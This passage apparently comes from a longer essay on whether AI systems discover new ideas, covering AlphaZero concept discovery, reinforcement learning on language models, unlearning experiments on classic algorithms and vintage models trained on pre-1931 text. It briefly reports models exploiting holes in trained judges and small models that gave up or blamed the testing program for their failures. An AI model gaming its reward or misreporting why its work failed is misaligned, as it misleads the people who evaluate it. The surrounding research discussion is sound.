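AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess in much the same way. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reported many close matches between AlphaZero's internal signals and human concepts, although the program had never seen a human game. It is harder to find out whether AlphaZero also formed concepts that people lacked.

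Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts by comparing the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the network's internal signals at step *t* of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ its signals at the same step of a rejected one. The researchers searched for the vector *v* with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁ (the sum of the sizes of its entries) for which

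*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

Such a vector represents something at least as strong in AlphaZero's plan as in the alternative at every step. Keeping the vector small leaves most of its entries at zero. The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI player improve faster in positions where the concept applies. The concept also had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

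In one of their examples, White's queen and rooks are close to Black's exposed king, and most players would press the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero withdraws the queen instead and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but no other plan keeps White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions. Afterwards, they appeared to find its moves more often than before. This is weak evidence, because there were only four players and practice may explain some of the improvement. Even the people in this experiment learned more from examples than from statements, because the concepts are hard to describe in words without oversimplifying them.

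This seems to weaken Heninger's claim that networks can't leave the span of their inputs, but doesn't refute it. Schut and colleagues measured something similar and found that, in two late layers of the network, AlphaZero's games covered more dimensions than grandmasters' games did. A network can therefore go beyond the span of human play. But AlphaZero's inputs were its own games, and Schut and colleagues say that the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that go against the usual principles of chess, which Heninger would call recombination.

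### A game that began with human replays

Go and chess suit self-play unusually well. Their rules are exact, so a program can play as many games as it has time for, and every game has a clear result. A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Even two Go players who move at random will finish a game, and one of them will win, so the program can learn from the first game.

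The strategy game *StarCraft II* also has exact rules and a clear winner, but DeepMind's program AlphaStar started with human examples. A player has to gather resources, build a base and assemble an army, and random clicking will hardly ever do all of this in a useful order. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that AlphaStar first learned to predict the actions in recorded human games. According to Google DeepMind (2019), imitation alone let it beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time, which put it at about the level of a "gold" human player. Reinforcement learning then took it past 99.8% of active players, as Google DeepMind reported later that year.

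Language models have the same difficulty at the start. An attempt at a hard problem can run to thousands of words, and if every attempt ends in the wrong answer, there is nothing to reward.

### Rewarding correct answers

Developers often use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as math problems with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends checks of this sort wherever they are possible, because a model can find the holes in a judge that is itself a trained network. One common procedure is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO:

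1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward *r*, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average *μ* and divides by the standard deviation *σ*. The result is the attempt's "advantage", *A* = (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*.
4. It changes the weights so that tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in the other attempts become less likely.
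5. The changed model makes new attempts, and the cycle starts again.

If two of eight attempts succeed, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### What many attempts reveal

A model that answers correctly once in a hundred tries looks almost useless on an ordinary test. To find such rare successes, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts and *c* of them are correct, the estimate is

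pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. For example, four attempts with one correct answer form six possible pairs. Three of those pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 50%.

Training can raise a model's score at one value of *k* and lower it at another. For example, a base model might solve each problem in a test on 1% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it might solve half of the problems on 90% of attempts and never solve the rest.

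| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 16 | 15% | 50% |
| 64 | 47% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 69 attempts per problem. The trained model is the better choice for a single attempt, since it is 45 times as likely to answer correctly. But after training, the model can solve only half the problems it could solve before, and no new ones.

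### The case for sharpening

Real models behaved much like this in a well-known test by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared models' performance on math, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

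A model that gets hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. In a test of school math, the base model solved 25 problems in less than 5% of its attempts, and it wrote at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of them. For only two problems, they also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that it could easily have written them.

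Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. A small model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did better than its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. This seems to count against Benson-Tilsen's guess, because the student gained more from another system's text than comparable models gained from their own search. But DeepSeek had trained R1 with reinforcement learning, so R1 may have found those solutions through its own search. Yue and colleagues would presumably say that R1 was only drawing on its own, much larger base model. In that case the student had access to more human text through its teacher.

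Some recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes a small number of important changes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) had a base model write solutions to math problems, but substituted the trained model's top choice for the next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. The substitutions affected only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Making the base model favor its own most likely solutions did not reliably do as well on competition problems, so training must have changed some of the model's preferences as well as strengthening them. Changing 4% of the tokens can still matter a lot, because a single choice of method may decide how the rest of a proof goes.

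It is also not obvious what it means for a skill to be "already in" the base model. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any solution at all. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually do the same, and say that what matters is whether the base model succeeds within a realistic number of attempts. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the model gets each step right half the time. The chance of getting all 20 right is

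(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

This model can do every step, but in practice it can't solve the problem. If training makes it succeed every time, it seems reasonable to say the model has gained a skill, even though it already had every part of that skill.

### From no successes to nearly all

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve if training runs long enough. The gains came on puzzles the base model did badly on, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. But Sun, Cao and colleagues point out in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) that such evidence usually comes from training on a large mixture of tasks, which makes it hard to see how a new strategy arose. They therefore built a cleaner set of programming problems called DELTA.

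Some of the problems come from *Manufactoria*, an old computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language, with instructions that remove a color from the front of the tape or add one to the end. In one family of problems, the program had to accept every tape that contained a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The small model Qwen3-4B solved none of these problems, even with 128 attempts at each.

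Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the model never produced a success to reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of tests that a program passed. Progress stalled after about 100 training steps, with hardly any fully correct programs, but the model could now succeed occasionally. When they went back to rewarding only fully correct programs, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. Anyone who had stopped after 400 steps would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

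This skill may not have been entirely new. The model had to work out how to use a new programming language, but finding a sequence in a string is a standard exercise in computer science that it had surely come across in pretraining. The same recipe failed completely on a harder family of *Manufactoria* problems. In a separate test, models learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, but they solved almost none of the problems that required a different kind of insight, such as recognizing a starting position from which the ball repeats its path forever.

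In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed the doubt about pretraining by generating all of the pretraining data themselves. Their model learned rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as *ae* → *c* and *bc* → *a*. It then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and was rewarded only if that letter was correct. The harder problems took more steps than the model had room to write. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model never succeeded in 1,024 attempts per problem, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

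The trained model managed this by merging rules. Since *ae* becomes *c* and *bc* becomes *a*, it could rewrite *bae* as *a* in one step. At first it only got better at using single rules. Merged rules then became more common, and after about 12,500 rounds of training they outnumbered the single ones. By the end, most of the merged rules it used were ones it had discovered earlier. Similarly, the program GIPS found a faster way to add by using its own record to find and cut unnecessary steps.

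Training only on the model's successful attempts did not work as well as GRPO, which also uses the failed ones. A successful attempt may contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and a model trained on that attempt learns to repeat the step. GRPO makes the model less likely to take an invalid step that is more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, even though some successful attempts contain it.

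This experiment comes closer than most to the path Benson-Tilsen describes. The model created its own small elements, one merged rule at a time, and as they accumulated, its whole approach to the problems changed. But the problems were all of one kind, and the researchers had pushed the model toward shortcuts by limiting how much it could write.

The result also held for a real language model on one other task. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, using meaningless symbols for the operations so that it couldn't recall the rules of logic. It solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficult levels within 16 attempts, while the version before reinforcement learning rarely solved any within 1,024. It also found a simplification that nobody had shown it and that training had never required. "*X* or (*Y* xor *Y*)" is the same as *X*, because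 "*Y* xor *Y*" is always false, and the model applied this correctly in seven of nine circuits.

### Putting known skills together

If pretraining supplies the basic skills and reinforcement learning combines them, a lot depends on how easily a model learns to combine. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model separate operations on strings and then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. For example, if *f* reverses a string and *g* repeats its last letter, then *g*(*f*(cat)) is "tacc". The model could then handle combinations it had not seen, including some with more than two operations. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the same data token by token had none of these effects.

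The model did not learn to combine operations when its reinforcement learning covered only one at a time. Yuan and colleagues suspect that researchers have often missed new skills because they tested models on tasks where the base model was already doing well. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study led by Yiyou Sun, partly matches the finding about single operations. Models that had practiced two math skills separately did well on each, often above 69%, but almost always failed on problems that needed both. In DELTA, by contrast, models that had practiced separate kinds of bouncing-ball program solved 60–70% of some combinations, up from nearly zero. Sun and colleagues think the results differ because pieces of code can often be joined as they are, while a math problem may need a new idea to connect its parts.

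Other researchers could not use reinforcement learning to teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had studied examples of two-part algebra problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. A model that knew the same individual skills but had seen no combined examples did not improve at all. The paper notes that this finding is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

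Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a likely explanation. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings: F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any ten. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Qu gave copies of three small models different preparation and then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on problems that combined two to four operations:

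| What the model had studied | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 64 attempts, before | 64 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, and 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| F and G, and 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

The table includes results that support each side of the dispute. In the last row, the model could already solve most of the problems, and reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable. In the row above, reinforcement learning let the model solve many problems it couldn't solve before. In the second row, the model could do F and G perfectly but never combined them successfully, so there was nothing to reward.

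Another model, Gemma-3-1B, had the same preparation as the model in the second row and also scored zero on the test, but reinforcement learning raised its score to 47.6%. Qu later found in the records that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to work. The models in Yuan and colleagues' study may also have had a few such successes, which the models in *Select and Improve* may have lacked.

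Some of Qu's models had never practiced G alone and had seen it only inside 300 combined examples. Before reinforcement learning, they almost always failed when asked to do G by itself, yet afterward they solved 17–40% of the combined problems in one attempt. Mancoridis and colleagues found the opposite gap with definitions, where models could state a concept but not use it. Testing for a skill by name can miss one that the model uses as part of a larger task.

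A similar head start made a large difference in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), where models had to apply four string operations in a row. Reinforcement learning alone left them below 3%. Models that first trained on combined examples reached about 40% on one version of the task and 48% on another, and reinforcement learning then raised those scores to about 50% and 61%.

Larger models also seem to benefit from practice in combining skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practiced on pairs of math problems where solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights then got 69.4% right, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with 30 billion weights got 78.4% right, compared with 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that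 practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while practice on the separate skills helped less with combined tasks.

### What decides the outcome

In December 2025, Zhang, Neubig and Yue showed in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that experiments on the same base model can support either side of the dispute, depending on the problems used. They pretrained small models on computer-generated word problems, such as ones about animals in a zoo, that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. Then they used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. They counted a solution only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

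Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on problems of 2 to 10 operations, but never pass@128. The models could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had no room to show new skills. On longer problems, training could raise pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. The most useful training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally. Training on these also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on the hardest problems worked less well because the model had so few successes to learn from.

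This explains much of Yue and colleagues' results. They tested models mostly on standard math and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, so Zhang and colleagues would expect sharpening there. Their finding is good evidence about the models and training methods of early 2025 on familiar kinds of problem, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can't add skills anywhere.

A model doesn't always need occasional successes to learn, since partial credit can replace them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can learn behavior its base model would practically never produce, as long as the reward is correct and gives enough information along the way. DELTA's scores for passing some of the tests are an example of such a reward. Some of the guidance still comes from people, because the person who designs the reward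 lets the model know when it is getting closer to a solution, though not how to reach it.

Reinforcement learning also needs relevant pretraining to build on. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the setting of the problems, for example from zoos to schools, while keeping the arithmetic the same. When problems in the new setting made up none of the pretraining text, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning could not transfer the skill. When they made up 1%, even though all of them were the simplest problems, with two operations, models learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations.

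The arrangement of steps in the pretraining data also matters. Abdulsalam and colleagues gave two models about the same number of examples of the step that shortens a string. These steps tended to follow one another in the first model's data and were scattered in the second's. Only the first model went on to merge rules extensively. A model may therefore need to see steps in sequence, as in a worked solution, before it can find shortcuts through them.

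The new skills in these experiments come from both pretraining and the model's own search. Pretraining gives the model the elements, mostly through examples rather than stated rules, and search combines them into procedures that no text contained. AlphaGo Zero shows that search can work without any human material in a game, but nobody has shown the same for a language model, and Zhang and colleagues' failures at 0% and 0.1% suggest that it would be difficult.

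These experiments with language models all used smaller models and shorter training runs than those of the leading companies. A longer process could go much further from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues suggest retesting a model periodically, because problems it couldn't solve before occasionally become solvable as it improves, and it can practice on those next. Each round would build on skills from the previous one, so after many rounds the model's abilities might depend little on any particular text. This would require a steady supply of harder problems and a reliable way to check the answers.

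## Tests that take the answer out of the literature

A language model that solves a famous problem may only be remembering the solution, which it has probably read many times. To find out what a model can create itself, researchers have suppressed its memory of a solution, trained models only on text older than a discovery, and built artificial worlds whose laws aren't described in any book. So far, models have rediscovered simple ideas far more often than surprising ones, but most of the models tested were small.

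### Forgetting an algorithm and inventing it again

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested three models on 20 classic computer science algorithms. They used unlearning, which suppresses a chosen piece of knowledge in an existing model and leaves the rest in place. The cleanest test would be to train a new model on text that never mentions the algorithm, but that would cost far too much.

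For each algorithm, the researchers made a separate copy of the model and asked it questions about that algorithm. A second model read the answers and gave a reward of 1 to any that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. The researchers used these rewards to train the copy to hide what it knew, with GRPO, a method developers also use to teach skills. At first nearly every answer revealed something and earned no reward, so they had to start the process with examples of a model declining to answer. By the end, between 90% and 96% of the models' answers to new questions revealed nothing.

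Each copy then received a programming problem that called for the algorithm it had forgotten. The program had to pass a set of tests within a time limit, which ruled out slower methods. The model could run code, and when a submission failed, another copy of the same model commented on what had gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues gave the problem in three forms: with no hint, with a general hint about the approach, and with a step-by-step description in ordinary language. The model made 128 attempts at each form.

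Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any of the three models, which had between 4 and 12 billion weights. An earlier version of the paper, from April 2026, covered only ten algorithms, and its conclusions were more optimistic.

### Dijkstra and Strassen

Two of the algorithms show how much the results vary. Edsger Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route through a network. Suppose the road from A to B takes 4 minutes, A to C takes 1, and C to B takes 2. Starting from A, the algorithm first fixes the time to the nearest place, C, at 1 minute. It then checks the roads out of C and lowers the time to B from 4 minutes to 3. It keeps fixing the time to the nearest remaining place and updating the times to that place's neighbors until it has covered the whole map, and each of these steps is a sensible thing to try.

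Volker Strassen's algorithm multiplies matrices, which are square tables of numbers. For two small tables with rows (*a*, *b*), (*c*, *d*) and (*e*, *f*), (*g*, *h*), the top left entry of the product is *ae* + *bg*, and the ordinary method needs eight multiplications for all four entries. Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Four of them are

*p*₁ = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*), *p*₂ = *d*(*g* − *e*), *p*₃ = (*a* + *b*)*h*, *p*₄ = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*)

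and the top left entry is *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₃ + *p*₄. Multiplying this out produces a lot of unwanted terms, such as *ah* and *de*, and they all cancel. To multiply large tables, the method splits them into quarters and treats each quarter as if it were a number, over and over, so one multiplication saved at every level reduces the work from about *n*³ steps to about *n*^2.81. Nothing in the problem suggests starting with (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*).

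This is how often two of the models succeeded:

| | Before unlearning, no hint | After unlearning, no hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 100.0% | 55.5% | 70.3% | 85.9% |
| Dijkstra, Gemma-4-12B | 52.3% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Strassen, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Strassen, Gemma-4-12B | 60.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
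| All 20, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| All 20, Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

The results only partly support the conclusion that models can invent a natural algorithm but not a strange one. Dijkstra's algorithm was the one least fully removed from all three models, and between 18% and 28% of their answers about it still revealed something about it, so they may have recalled part of it rather than invented it. Qwen couldn't solve the Strassen problem even before the algorithm was removed, so its failure afterward isn't evidence about invention. Gemma's result is more informative, because it could write the program before the removal and when given a description of the idea, but it never produced the idea without one.

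Gemma also did better on Dijkstra's problem after forgetting the algorithm. Perhaps the original model used a standard version of the algorithm that didn't meet the time limit, while the modified model had to work from the problem it was given.

An algorithm can be easy to write but hard to invent. Zhao and colleagues took difficulty ratings from a Chinese programming site. Between them, the models they tested recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with low ratings, but none of the six with high ratings. The easy algorithm they missed was the Boyer–Moore majority vote, which finds who has more than half of the votes. It goes through the votes one at a time, keeping track of one candidate and a counter. The counter goes up by 1 for each vote that matches the candidate and down by 1 for each that doesn't, and when it is at zero, the next vote becomes the new candidate. For the votes A, B, A, C,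 A, this ends on A, who has three of the five. No model came up with this method without a hint, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking got it right every time once it had the steps.

The hints also allow a direct comparison of reading and creating, because the model and the problem stay the same. Reading the steps more than doubled Qwen's average, while a general hint added less than nine points. With the steps, Qwen solved all 20 problems at least once, compared with half without hints. As in the experiments with documents in context, the model could use a clear statement well while it was there to read, although here the description may also have restored some of what it had forgotten.

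### How far to trust the forgetting

Unlearning does not remove knowledge as thoroughly as never having read it. Scraps of the algorithm may remain in the weights, and the model still knows many later ideas that people built on it. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their results as an approximate upper bound:

recovery by a model that never read the algorithm ≤ recovery after unlearning

If a model fails even with these leftovers to help it, it would presumably have failed without them too.

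The bound may not hold if unlearning also damages the ability to invent. Gemma's average score on a set of competition math problems fell from 82.2% to 68.0% after unlearning, and the copy that had forgotten the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, a method used in data compression, scored 45.6%. Training a model not to mention an idea may also teach it to avoid the idea when it is needed. To reduce this risk, Zhao and colleagues trained only on questions about the algorithm, not on programming problems. The models did well with step-by-step hints, which suggests that they could still write the code but doesn't rule out that they had learned to avoid the idea.

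In a milder experiment, the researchers left the weights alone and stopped the model from writing the first token of any algorithm's name. This reduced the success rate by an average of 23.2 percentage points across four models. Blocking those tokens also interfered with ordinary writing, but scores on general programming and math tests fell by only 3.7 and 6.0 points. One problem asked for the links with the lowest total weight that could be removed to split a network in two. Qwen3-4B-Thinking had solved it 69.5% of the time by recalling the Stoer–Wagner algorithm by name. Without the name, it never succeeded, and in one attempt it only looked for the single point whose links had the lowest total weight. The model probably still had the algorithm stored but needed the name to retrieve it, which resembles what Calderon and colleagues found with facts that models had stored but could not recall.

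Neither of the two small models in the same experiment could solve the Stoer–Wagner problem without names, but models with 27 and 31 billion weights solved it in 31.2% and 68.8% of attempts. Zhao and colleagues didn't try unlearning on the larger models, and the leading companies' systems are more capable still. The 30.1% average is therefore an upper bound for one small model, and we can infer little from it about the best systems of 2026.

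More time to think did not help the small models find new ideas. Without comments on their failures, their later attempts became shorter, and some gave up or said the testing program was at fault. Zhao and colleagues call this "thought collapse". Comments from a copy of the same model raised Qwen's average from 20.5% to 30.1%, and comments from a stronger model raised it to 36.6%. But with or without comments, Qwen solved exactly half of the algorithms at least once. A model seems to choose an approach at the start and then mostly refine it, so a fresh attempt is more likely to reach a new algorithm than another round of corrections.

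### A model that stops at 1911

If a model is trained only on text from before a discovery, nothing about the discovery has to be removed from it later. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911, then seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. People have started to call this the Einstein test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), a report by Zhang Jiaxin (2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the proposal and the first attempts at something like it.

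The choice of cutoff year matters. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, argued that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, and made a first calculation of how gravity bends light. A model with a 1911 cutoff could read all of this, but it would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and find the equations. That would be an extraordinary achievement, though a model with a 1904 cutoff would have to create much more of the theory.

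A vintage model is a model trained only on old text. The largest well-known one is talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computing. Comparing the two shows what a model gains from the last century of writing. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. About half of that difference disappeared when the researchers removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930.

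Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could write computer programs, which did not exist in 1930. They showed each model a few short programs in the language Python and gave it 100 chances at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a program that disguises a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet:

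new letter = (old letter + 5) mod 26

Talkie had to write the program that recovers the message, and it did so by changing the plus sign to a minus. This correct one-character change suggests the model had some idea of what it means to undo an operation. It may have got that idea from old books on arithmetic or ciphers, in which case only its use in Python would be new.

### Text that is scarce and leaks

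A vintage model is a fair test only if its training text contains nothing from after the cutoff, which is hard to ensure. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues wrote a program to remove documents with out-of-place phrases, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie could name the president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. A few pages about relativity left in the training text could spoil the Einstein test in the same way.

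Modern knowledge can also get in after the main training. To teach talkie to converse, Levine and colleagues used questions and answers from old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, but then had Claude, a modern model, grade its replies and hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this makes talkie's behavior less true to its period. Modern programs for reading scanned pages are another source of modern knowledge, because although they are more accurate than older ones, they sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

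Older scanning programs make so many mistakes that models learn more slowly from their output. In one experiment, with the same amount of computing, training on this output gave models only 30% of the benefit of training on text that people had typed out. Removing the most obvious errors raised this to 70%.

There is also not much old text to begin with:

| Vintage model | Cutoff | Weights | Training text |
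|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

The figures for TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project in Polish. Llama 3 trained on about 58 times as much text as talkie and nearly 700 times as much as GPT-1900. The models with the earliest cutoffs would make the most interesting tests, but they have the least text to train on.

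Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, at about the level of GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared. *Chronologic* (2026), a September test of how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-weight talkie. Talkie was good at judging which wording fitted an earlier period, but its conversational version scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which few people would have expected to discover general relativity.

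### Hints in the question

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and tried to lead it to quantum mechanics and relativity. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one version was trained on physics texts after its general training, and then on answering questions about physics. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain.

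One of these observations was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. If light were only a wave, a brighter beam should give each electron more energy. In fact, brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't make them any faster. Their greatest possible energy depends on the light's frequency *f*:

*E* = *hf* − *W*

Here *h* is a constant of nature and *W* is the energy an electron needs to escape from the metal. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in packets of size *hf*.

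According to Zhang Jiaxin, Hla's model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. But the model didn't develop the idea, and most of its attempts failed. It could write plausible sentences about physics without understanding why they might be true, and it was usually imitating phrases from its old books. Those books probably discussed Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so even the idea of pulses may have come partly from its reading. To get further, a model would have to connect the size of a pulse to the light's frequency and find that this gives the right energies.

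Near-misses like this are easy to overrate because the person reading the answers knows what to look for. A model that produces hundreds of vague remarks about light will probably produce one that sounds like quantum theory, but a physicist in 1900 would have had no reason to choose it over the others.

The questions can also give away part of the answer. Hla's model received a description of Einstein's elevator, the thought experiment behind the claim that gravity and acceleration have the same effects. A person in a closed elevator can't tell whether it is standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space. This was one of the main steps toward general relativity, so a model that starts with the elevator has already been given an important part of the idea. Even a plain list of puzzling observations is a hint, because physics in 1900 had many unexplained observations and someone had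 to choose which ones mattered. Zhao and colleagues' problems have the same weakness because they specify how fast the solution must be. This reveals that a solution that fast exists, which Strassen couldn't have known in advance.

Rewards can also leak modern knowledge. If the person or program that scores a vintage model's reasoning has learned modern physics, the scores can lead the model toward modern answers even if all of its training text is old.

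One remedy would be to mix real puzzles with false ones. In 1903, for example, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which turned out not to exist. If a model proposes radically new physics to explain N-rays as readily as it does to explain the photoelectric effect, its successes deserve little credit.

### The leap to new axioms

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models would fail the Einstein test however well someone designed it. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, with experience at the bottom and the axioms of a theory at the top. Scientists can deduce consequences from the axioms and check them against experience, but no logical path leads from experience up to the axioms, so scientists have to jump.

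Zahavy describes the jump using three kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished. Deduction applies a rule to a case and predicts the result. Induction finds a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction begins with a surprising result and invents something that would explain it. The argument is then roughly this:

1. Nobody can deduce the axioms of a new theory, because they are what the deductions start from.
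2. Induction needs plenty of data, and Einstein had almost none that pointed to a new theory of gravity.
3. General relativity therefore required abduction.
4. Language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but they have no mechanism for abduction.

The second step is the most interesting, because much of the case for learning from data assumes that a good theory is a short summary of many observations. Newton's theory already summarized the observations extremely well. The only known anomaly was a tiny drift in the orbit of Mercury. Einstein's main clue was something that Newton's theory got right. In that theory, an object has one mass that resists acceleration, *mᵢ*, and another that gravity pulls on, *m_g*, so a falling object obeys

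*mᵢ* · *a* = *m_g* · *g*

If the two masses are equal, they cancel, and everything falls with the same acceleration *g*. Experiments had shown that they were equal to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory doesn't explain why. Einstein decided that this needed an explanation and found one by imagining what a person would feel while falling or riding in an accelerating room. To do something similar, Zahavy thinks an AI system would need a realistic simulation of the physical world, where it could try things out before putting them into words.

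The fourth step is the weakest. Abduction, as Peirce describes it, is ordinary. When astronomers noticed Mercury's drift, they kept Newton's law and supposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. That abduction was mistaken, but language models make the same kind of guess whenever they suggest what might be wrong with a car or a computer program. Einstein changed the law instead of adding a planet. Zahavy's claim has to be that models can't invent new rules, and he argues more convincingly that this is hard than that it is impossible. A model that learned from text by induction may still propose a rule that no text contains and then test it, particularly if reinforcement learning has rewarded it for doing so.

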